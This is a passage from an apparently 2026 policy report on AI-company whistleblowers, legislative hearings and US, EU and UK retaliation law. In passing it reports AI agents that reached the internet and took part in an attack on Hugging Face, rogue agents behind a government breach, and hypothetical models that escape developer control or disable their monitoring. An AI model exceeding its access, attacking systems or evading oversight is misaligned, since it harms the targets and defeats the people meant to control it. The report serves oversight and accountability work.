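Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had testified on 5 October 2021 to another Senate subcommittee, also chaired by Blumenthal. Before leaving the company, she copied thousands of pages of internal research, which reached the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. According to one slide, Facebook's Instagram app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

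Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had not worked on some of the subjects she discussed. These objections hurt her credibility much less than they could have if she had offered only her opinion, because Facebook's own researchers had written the slides.

The company therefore had to argue about the research itself. It published annotated versions of some slides and pointed out that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already reported problems with body image. The documents let outsiders check the claims of both Haugen and her critics. For example, outsiders could read the slide and the note together and see that some press accounts had overstated the finding.

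Her testimony also had more visible consequences than Saunders's. In October 2023, dozens of American states sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in lawsuits that drew heavily on its internal research. A children's online safety bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

An AI researcher could bring a committee a document such as a risk assessment showing that a team had skipped a test. Since copying the file is risky, it may be safer to tell committee staff the document's title and who has it. The committee can then demand it from the company.

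### New York, 5 October 2026

The New York City Council questioned departed researchers and company representatives on the same day. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. According to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, the hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers.

Three former researchers testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and left Anthropic in September, testified voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. It is not public whether Kokotajlo and Turner had asked for subpoenas as legal cover.

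OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to a New York City Council hearing on AI only after the office of the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also took part. Three of the four company witnesses worked in policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

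SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX and formerly xAI, ignored a subpoena and did not appear. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reported that it agreed to appear two days after the New York City Council announced that it would go to court. On 16 October, the Council's technology committee heard Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a SpaceX government-affairs manager, and Devin Kim, a former employee. Kim says the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* includes his testimony.

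The table sets out some of the former employees' most specific claims.

| Witness | Claim | How the witness would know | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI writes most of the code at AI companies, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Worked at two developers until September 2026 | Records of who reviewed each change to the code |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had reached the internet during the Hugging Face attack | Second-hand, since he left OpenAI in 2024 | Security alerts and staff messages from July 2026 |
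| Turner | Google signed a contract with the Pentagon while senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages of terms and oversight measures he had proposed | Wrote the proposal and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind | The proposal, and the dates of the review and the signature |
| Kim | Three of SpaceXAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training | Worked there at the time | Staff lists and job descriptions |

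Much of this was not entirely new, since Turner had published his account in July and Coxon had made his main warning on social media in September. The hearing added sworn answers, a searchable transcript and the chance to compare insiders' claims with the companies'.

The Council did not always use that chance well. Menin asked each company to give a number for the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as 20%. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". But nobody can reliably calculate that number. The Council could have raised Coxon's claim with the companies by asking what share of last month's code changes a person had read, which somebody at each company could have looked up.

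Dwyer was also asked about the researchers OpenAI had dismissed four days earlier. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether they were dismissed for sharing information, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. At the October follow-up, Castillo Madrid said she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of his allegations. Both answers may well have been true, but a company that chooses its own witness can send someone who doesn't know the answer to an awkward question.

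At the October session, Menin also independently checked Castillo Madrid's testimony that SpaceXAI was focused on safety. She showed that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds, and told Castillo Madrid that the testimony was not credible, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*. A legislator can run this kind of check on a publicly available product, but not on an unreleased model.

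At the time of the hearing, the Council was considering ten bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of fines. Menin also invited current employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Confidentiality may matter more to current employees, who could lose their jobs, than to the former employees at the hearing.

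### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

The day after the New York hearing, Jason Kwon of OpenAI appeared before a 12-member joint committee of the Australian parliament to explain the Medicare breach. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) that Sam Altman declined to attend.

Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to the affected organisations. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This admission is important because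 it means the government could not have relied on its own detection.

The committee had no independent way to confirm some other answers at the hearing. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and devotes a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to making models behave as intended. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The government could check the dates of the breach and the notice against its own records, but only someone inside OpenAI could say who had decided to delay the notice.

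Committees of the Australian parliament can usually summon witnesses, and either house can punish contempt with a fine or imprisonment. Those powers do little against someone who stays in the United States, so the committee depended on OpenAI's wish to repair its reputation. The UK Parliament's powers are weak even against witnesses in the United Kingdom. In 2019 the House of Commons found that the political adviser Dominic Cummings had committed contempt by refusing to appear before a committee, and the only penalty was a formal reprimand.

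### The Hawley and Federal Trade Commission probes

On 9 September 2026 Hawley, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. His letter asked OpenAI for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. OpenAI's spokesman pointed to the detailed report the company had already published. OpenAI's answers to the letter do not appear to be public.

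The central dispute is what OpenAI knew and when. Hawley wrote that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) pointed out that the outside assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI found out. The assessors concentrated on one week in July, so they did not cover the first messages in May. They also could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity.

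Questioning staff could help settle this, whereas a letter to the chief executive will at best bring an answer that lawyers have edited. An engineer could say when the team first noticed the messages, whom it told and what that person did next. Deposing several engineers separately would make it harder for them to agree on a version of events beforehand.

Senate rules let subcommittees subpoena witnesses, though committees usually require a vote or the agreement of the senior member of the other party. Hawley's letter was only a request, as were the letters from Greg Casar and other House Democrats, whose party is in the minority and controls no committee. When House members asked for incident logs by 24 August, OpenAI supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

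The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has stronger tools. It can send a civil investigative demand, which requires a company or person to produce documents, answer questions in writing or testify under oath. If the recipient refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

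When the FTC demands testimony from a company, it lists the topics, and the company must choose a witness who can testify to what it knows or can reasonably find out about them. If the dismissals had been on such a list, OpenAI could not properly have sent a witness who knew nothing about them. The agency can also call a particular engineer by name. It normally takes this testimony in private, which spares the witness publicity but not the employer's attention if the company's lawyers learn of the interview.

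The FTC has a separate power to order companies to answer written questions about how they do business, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to learn about chatbots that act as companions. Company staff and lawyers write the answers, which are therefore less likely to reveal internal disagreement. The FTC has not said publicly which power it is using in the 2026 probe.

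The FTC's legal remit also limits which concerns it can act on. If a company tells customers that it tests every model thoroughly and its engineers know otherwise, the FTC may have a case for deception. It has a much weaker basis for acting on an engineer's view that a legal and honestly described practice is too dangerous.

### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the parts of the EU AI Act that apply to developers of general-purpose models. The Act does not let the Commission compel those developers' employees to give interviews.

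Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. The developer's legal representatives must supply them, though its lawyers may do so on its behalf. Article 92 lets the Commission test a model if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission needs to investigate risks at EU level. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

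These powers are substantial, but they do not cover what an employee would say without the company's lawyers as intermediaries. The Commission can ask an employee to talk voluntarily, but neither article requires the employee to answer or sets out a formal procedure for recording the interview.

Other European laws show that this gap was avoidable. The Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, expressly allows the Commission to interview anyone who consents, and to ask staff for explanations while inspecting a company's premises. The UK's Online Safety Act goes further, since the regulator Ofcom can require a company's employees to attend an interview during an investigation. Neither law covers the training of a frontier model as such.

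| Body | Power to question staff | If they refuse | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee | Subpoena to testify | Prosecution for contempt or a court order | Needs political agreement to issue the subpoena |
| FTC | Sworn testimony, from a named person or from the company | Court order | Must concern conduct that the FTC has power to police |
| New York City Council | Subpoena to testify under oath | Court order | Must concern the city's affairs |
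| Australian parliamentary committee | Summons | Fine or imprisonment for contempt | Hard to enforce abroad |
| European Commission under the AI Act | None over individuals; can demand documents, information and access to models | Fines on the company | Company lawyers may write the answers |

### Whether former staff are representative

Except for company representatives, every AI insider who testified at these hearings had already left the employer they criticised. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay, and their knowledge becomes outdated. Kokotajlo, for example, had left OpenAI more than two years before he testified in New York. Some former employees now work for organisations that campaign on AI, which gives them new interests.

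According to Mint, Coxon says that executives and senior researchers voice the same fears in private but tone them down for the press. Outsiders can't verify private conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who was still working on safety at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. More than 800 employees of AI companies had also signed the July letter calling for an effort to slow AI development. Some current employees therefore share the concern, although the signatures do not confirm Coxon's charge that the companies are reckless.

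Current staff have much more to lose by testifying than former employees do, including unvested equity and sometimes a visa. One would therefore expect most witnesses to be former employees whether many current staff share their concerns or only a few do. To learn how common those concerns are, a legislature would have to ask a broader group of staff, probably in private.

The objection is strongest against forecasts. Coxon thinks humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, and Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. A committee should not treat either estimate as the industry's view. The objection is much weaker against Kim's figure of three safety staff out of 200, which could be checked against a staff list whatever his reasons for speaking.

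Company witnesses aren't representative either. Their employers select and pay them, and often own the documents that could contradict their testimony. At the 2024 hearing, Hawley said the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. A committee can reduce both problems by questioning people on each side about the same event and then demanding the records.

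## Protection from retaliation in United States law

A subpoena gives a witness some protection, but employees who go to the government on their own initiative have to rely on laws against retaliation. Congress has usually written these laws for one industry at a time, after a scandal. As Sayidali and colleagues recount, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, though a bill has been pending since May 2025. California has passed one.

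A hypothetical case helps to compare these laws. A security engineer at a privately held frontier developer in San Francisco guards the company's model weights. She honestly believes that the next training run will produce a model able to escape the company's control. The run breaks no law. She tells her manager, who goes ahead anyway, so she describes the plan, including an unpublished training method, to an official at a federal agency. The company finds out and fires her.

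### The elements of a whistleblower statute

A whistleblower statute has six main elements, and an employee's case can fail on any of them.

A statute that defines covered employees narrowly can defeat a good case before anyone looks at the evidence. Sarbanes-Oxley originally protected employees of publicly traded companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department read this so strictly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later added subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended the law to employees of a public company's contractors.

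The statute also defines what an employee may disclose. Most laws cover only violations of law, and some cover only one kind, such as securities fraud. A few also cover dangers to the public that are not illegal.

Protection also depends on who receives the information. An employee may be protected when telling a regulator something but not when telling a journalist the same thing. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two Boeing auditors who had talked to a newspaper.

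Most statutes then require a reasonable belief. The employee must actually believe the claim, and a person with the same training and the same facts could have believed it too. Besides honesty, the engineer would therefore need something to support her view, such as test results from an earlier model.

Because an employer's motive is hard to prove, many federal statutes divide the burden of proof. The employee has to show that the disclosure was a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the employer's decision. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not also have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. If an AI developer said it had dismissed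 an engineer who had made a disclosure for using a forbidden messaging app, it would have to convince the court that it would have dismissed her for that alone. Evidence that her colleagues used the same app without punishment would weaken its case.

The remedies for retaliation depend on the statute. An employee who wins can usually get their old job back and recover lost pay and legal costs. Some statutes also allow double the lost pay or damages for other harm.

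### Securities law and Rule 21F-17

Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect the engineer, because her employer is privately held and she is not reporting fraud or a breach of SEC rules. The law covers employees of Google, whose parent company is publicly traded, but it would not protect an engineer there who reported the same concern.

Dodd-Frank also applies to private employers, and it lets employees sue directly in federal court for double back pay. But the employee must be reporting a possible breach of securities law, and in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the employee must have told the SEC before the employer retaliated. If the developer had promised investors that it would never start such a run without certain safeguards, and then started one without them, the engineer could report the broken promise to the SEC as possible fraud. This might protect her,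 but the official reading her report would want to know whether the company had misled investors, and could easily treat the danger of the run itself as a side issue.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, applies earlier, while an employee is still deciding whether to speak. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not need to find an employee who kept quiet as a result. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for warning employees that they could face discipline if they discussed internal investigations without the legal department's approval, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped from contacting its staff.

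The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, paid $225,000 over agreements that made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. J.P. Morgan paid that penalty over agreements it had asked clients to sign, so the rule protects clients as well as employees.

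A rule that bans certain wording in contracts can help people who never consult a lawyer. In a March 2026 report cited by Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. But Rule 21F-17 covers only communication with the SEC about securities, so a developer would not break it by forbidding its engineers to warn any other agency about a dangerous model.

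### Trade secrets and federal contracts

The engineer also revealed an unpublished training method, which the developer could call a trade secret. Congress created an immunity for some such disclosures in 2016, in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). It protects employees, contractors and consultants from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer doesn't, it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees in a federal trade-secret case against an employee who wasn't notified.

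This protection may be incomplete even for an employee who reports a crime. The immunity does not stop an employer from firing the employee, does not expressly block a claim for breach of contract, and does not excuse breaking into files. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts let the case continue because the record did not yet show that he met the conditions for immunity.

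The engineer's more basic problem is that she suspects no violation of law. She would be safer describing the danger in general terms and leaving out the method. But the method may be why she thinks the run is dangerous, and an official who does not know about it may be unable to judge her warning.

Two federal laws could help the engineer if her employer sells to the government. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor may not punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A similar law covers defence contractors. Neither clearly requires the danger to come from the contracted work. But each protects only disclosures to listed recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and officials who oversee the contract. A federal office that only tests AI models might not qualify.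 No court appears to have applied either law to a warning about a frontier model, so relying on them would be risky for her.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and has extra requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It builds on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry when they report violations of the law. SB 53 gives developers new legal duties, so there are more violations to report. Its sections 1107 and 1107.1 also allow certain employees to report a danger that breaks no law.

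Any employee of a developer can report a breach of the new duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the examples of a large developer departing from its published safety framework, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or failing to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services on time. The deadline is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the company's framework required a test before the training run and the company skipped it, the engineer could report that without having to show that the run was dangerous.

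Our engineer's company has followed its framework, so she needs the narrower protection in section 1107.1, which is available only to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase could include much of the workforce or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. The engineer has a good argument that she is covered, because her job is to prevent theft, and the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to loss of property. A colleague who writes the training code might see the same danger and have no protection. SB 53 excludes contractors, although developers use them for safety testing.

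The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

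- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Her fear fits the last of these. The size of the harm is harder to establish, since she would have to estimate the damage from a model that does not exist yet. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the law would not protect someone who expected 49 deaths, or who feared that a person would direct a model to carry out a huge cyberattack. The threshold also makes it hard to report early signs of trouble. An OpenAI employee who predicted the Hugging Face attack would have been describing an AI cyberattack, but would probably have struggled to foresee more than $1 billion in damage.

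SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, even though companies report their incidents to it. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law to that office might therefore have no protection, while one who reported a violation of the law there would be protected.

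If the engineer sues, she has to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company then has to meet the demanding standard described above. She can ask a court for an order protecting her job while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if she wins. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so the engineer's lawsuit is a much bigger deterrent.

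SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures, so it addresses some of the same problems as Rule 21F-17. Its treatment of trade secrets is less clear. The general law in section 1102.5 has an exception for employers acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. Section 1107.1 does not repeat that exception, which may help the engineer, but courts have not yet decided how the two sections interact.

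Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it should receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors should receive the reports and responses at least every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. The monthly updates let employees see when nothing is being done and take the concern to the government, and the quarterly sharing makes it hard for directors to claim they were not informed.

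Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who is honest but mistaken may therefore be unprotected. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and then have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company retaliates.

### New York and Illinois

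New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no protection for employees. They can instead use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry. It protects reports to a public body, including a federal agency, about a practice that the employee reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the potential harm is not catastrophic. The employee must first make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless an exception applies, such as imminent and serious danger.

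If the engineer worked in New York, she would have a much easier case. She has already told her manager, and she would not have to show that 50 people might be hurt or that safety incidents were part of her job.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act would also protect an engineer in that state, whatever the state's own frontier law, SB 315, adds for employees. Since January 2025, the Act has covered reports to a government agency about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it requires only a good-faith belief. Most states protect only reports of broken laws (Sayidali et al.), so two employees of the same company could send the same warning and have very different rights because they work in different states.

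### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could remove much of that difference. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and applies to anyone who pays them for their work. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue.

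The bill protects disclosures about AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. William Saunders's warning to the Senate that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit this definition. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

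Under the bill, employees may take this information to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They may also report it to a supervisor or to someone else at the company who they reasonably believe can act on it. The bill protects testimony to Congress and help with official investigations, but not disclosures to the press or to a nonprofit. It would not have covered anything that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 told METR or Redwood Research. The list of permitted recipients may also leave out agencies that only test models, so an employee would have to choose carefully whom to tell.

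The employee would probably have a good case under the bill if she told a regulator. She needs only a reasonable belief that there is a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. But the company must also have failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau and colleagues, whose organisations support the bill, want Congress to delete this condition. They say that no comparable federal law contains it, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial.

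The condition may be less harmful than they fear. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee reasonably believes is an AI violation, so the engineer could argue that she needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But if the company commissioned a quick review after her complaint, its lawyers would cite it to argue that her belief was unreasonable. An employee who went straight to the government would have a weaker case, because the company would have had no chance to respond.

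Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not decided the case within 180 days, the employee could take it to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill divides the burden of proof in the same way as Sarbanes-Oxley. It gives employees up to six years to go to court, but they may have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, because those complaints would follow the procedure in an aviation whistleblower law that has a 90-day deadline. If a court applied that deadline, an engineer who waited a year to complain could lose her case.

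Employees who win their cases would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill does not say whether back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to between 86% and 112% of an engineer's normal total pay, or roughly what she had lost. Other damages might cover some of the equity, but Gitau and colleagues note that courts often treat such losses as speculative. They suggest naming equity in the bill.

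Under the bill, contracts also could not waive its rights, and employees could not be forced to take a dispute to private arbitration first. These provisions help someone who has already spoken and knows the law. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on agreements that discourage disclosures, modelled on Rule 21F-17. They also want protection for workers whose visas depend on their employer, and for outside evaluators such as METR's staff, whom the developer often does not pay.

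The bill is still in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

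Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure avoids a long debate, but a single senator can block it. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless the protections pass before then, perhaps in the defence bill, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority as eager to investigate technology companies but unclear about what it will do on AI. Support from both parties should help the bill, although it had that support in this Congress too.

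The table applies each law to the engineer's original case.

| Law | Does it protect her? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | A listed employer and a report about fraud |
| Dodd-Frank | No | A report to the SEC about a possible securities violation |
| Trade-secret immunity | No | A suspected violation of law |
| Federal contractor laws | Possibly | Whether her employer has a federal contract and the agency is a permitted recipient |
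| California section 1102.5 | No | A broken law, such as a breach of the company's safety framework |
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Probably | A narrow reading of "covered employee", or too little expected harm |
| New York section 740 | No, because she works in California | A job in New York |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | No, because she works in California | A job in Illinois |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not in force, but it probably would | An adequate response by the company, or an agency outside the bill's list |

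### Objections and replies

Developers mainly object that these laws put trade secrets at risk. An engineer who misjudges a danger could reveal a valuable method for no public benefit, and the company could not make it secret again if it leaked. Supporters can reply that the laws protect disclosures to officials, who have their own duty to keep secrets. A federal employee, for example, can go to prison for revealing a trade secret without authority. This reply is weaker for members of Congress, who can also receive disclosures under the federal bill, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate.

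The federal bill may do too little about trade secrets. It protects only employees' "lawful" acts, and a developer could argue that revealing a secret method to report a danger that breaks no law was unlawful, because the immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) covers only reports of suspected violations of law. The bill calls a failure to respond to a danger an "AI violation", but does not make that failure illegal. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of the dangers described in the bill. It could also address part of the companies' concern by limiting the immunity to details that an official needs to assess the danger.

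Employers can also object that they cannot know in advance what counts as a "substantial and specific danger". Gitau and colleagues reply that federal whistleblower law for government employees has used the phrase for decades. This answers the charge of vagueness well, but the case law may not favour AI employees. In a case about the head of the US Park Police, who had warned that staff shortages endangered the public, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An engineer can say a lot about how serious losing control of a model would be, but will find it harder to show how likely or how soon it is, since experts disagree about both.

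Nobody can reliably make the estimate that SB 53's numerical threshold requires of an engineer, although the threshold looks more precise. A better approach might be to list examples of reportable dangers, such as a model that has disabled its monitoring or a test showing that a model gives serious help with biological weapons. Employees and companies could recognise these without estimating how many people might die.

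A related worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could send a warning to gain legal protection. The requirement of reasonable belief rules out some of these cases, and an employer with good records of the poor work can still win. The worry is stronger for a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a disclosure. California already has such a presumption for some claims. Employers could rebut the presumption, but it would give employees who expect dismissal more reason to report a concern.

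The engineer's case suggests that existing laws are not enough, at least for dangers that break no law. She has a reasonable claim in California only because her job involves preventing theft, and many of her colleagues would have no claim. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he saw no giveaway to industry in the federal bill and that its flaw, if any, was not going far enough.

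Overlap could become a problem if Congress also overrides state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a draft House package would override state rules on how developers build models for a period of three years, and would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Whistleblower groups had already warned, in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), that overriding state law would remove protections for AI employees. Employees could lose protection even if Congress left California's whistleblower sections alone. They can report a developer for breaking its safety framework because SB 53 makes that illegal. If Congress cancelled the duty to follow the framework without creating an equivalent federal one, breaking the framework would no longer be a violation that employees could report.

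## Reporting rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The United States mostly protects whistleblowers one industry or one state at a time. The European Union has a general law, the Whistleblower Directive, which covers breaches of EU rules in about a dozen fields. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The United Kingdom protects workers in every industry, including when they report some dangers that don't involve breaking a rule. But British protection depends partly on who receives the report, and no body on the official list of recipients appears to have responsibility for frontier AI.

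### The Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches. Member states implement these standards in their own laws, so an employee in Paris relies on the French version. The standards cover employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers, as long as they learned of the breach through work. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covered it.

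A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, so a company that follows only the letter of the rules can still commit a breach. Employees can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. They can report through three routes.

| Route | When an employee may use it | Acknowledgement | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, through the employer's own channel (compulsory for companies with 50 or more workers) | At any time | Within 7 days | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement |
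| External, to a national authority | At any time, without telling the employer first | Within 7 days, unless this could expose the employee | Within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
| Public, for example on social media | After an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time, or at once if the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing | None | None |

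Feedback means telling the employee what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why. The recipient can give it before the investigation has finished, but the deadlines are still long for frontier AI. If someone at OpenAI had reported the agents' message board through an internal channel in mid-May 2026, the company could have met both deadlines without giving feedback until late August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face.

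The Directive makes retaliation easier for employees to prove in court than the American laws described above. An employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. The American laws first require the employee to show that the disclosure played a part in the decision. An employer that refused to explain a dismissal, as OpenAI did in public in October 2026, would probably lose under the Directive if the employee had made a covered report. The Directive also forbids retaliation through bad references and industry-wide blacklisting, which matter in a field with few employers.

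Non-disclosure agreements cannot block a covered report. Employees do not break any restriction on disclosure, including those protecting trade secrets, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal the breach. They cannot waive these rights, even by agreeing to private arbitration. The protection does not cover disclosing files unrelated to the breach or the crime of breaking into a computer to get information. Rules on classified information and confidential exchanges with lawyers still apply.

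An authority must keep the employee's name and any identifying details secret. It can reveal them only when the law requires this for an investigation or a court case, and must normally warn the employee first. Each country decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. If an employer identifies someone who reported anonymously, the Directive still protects that person.

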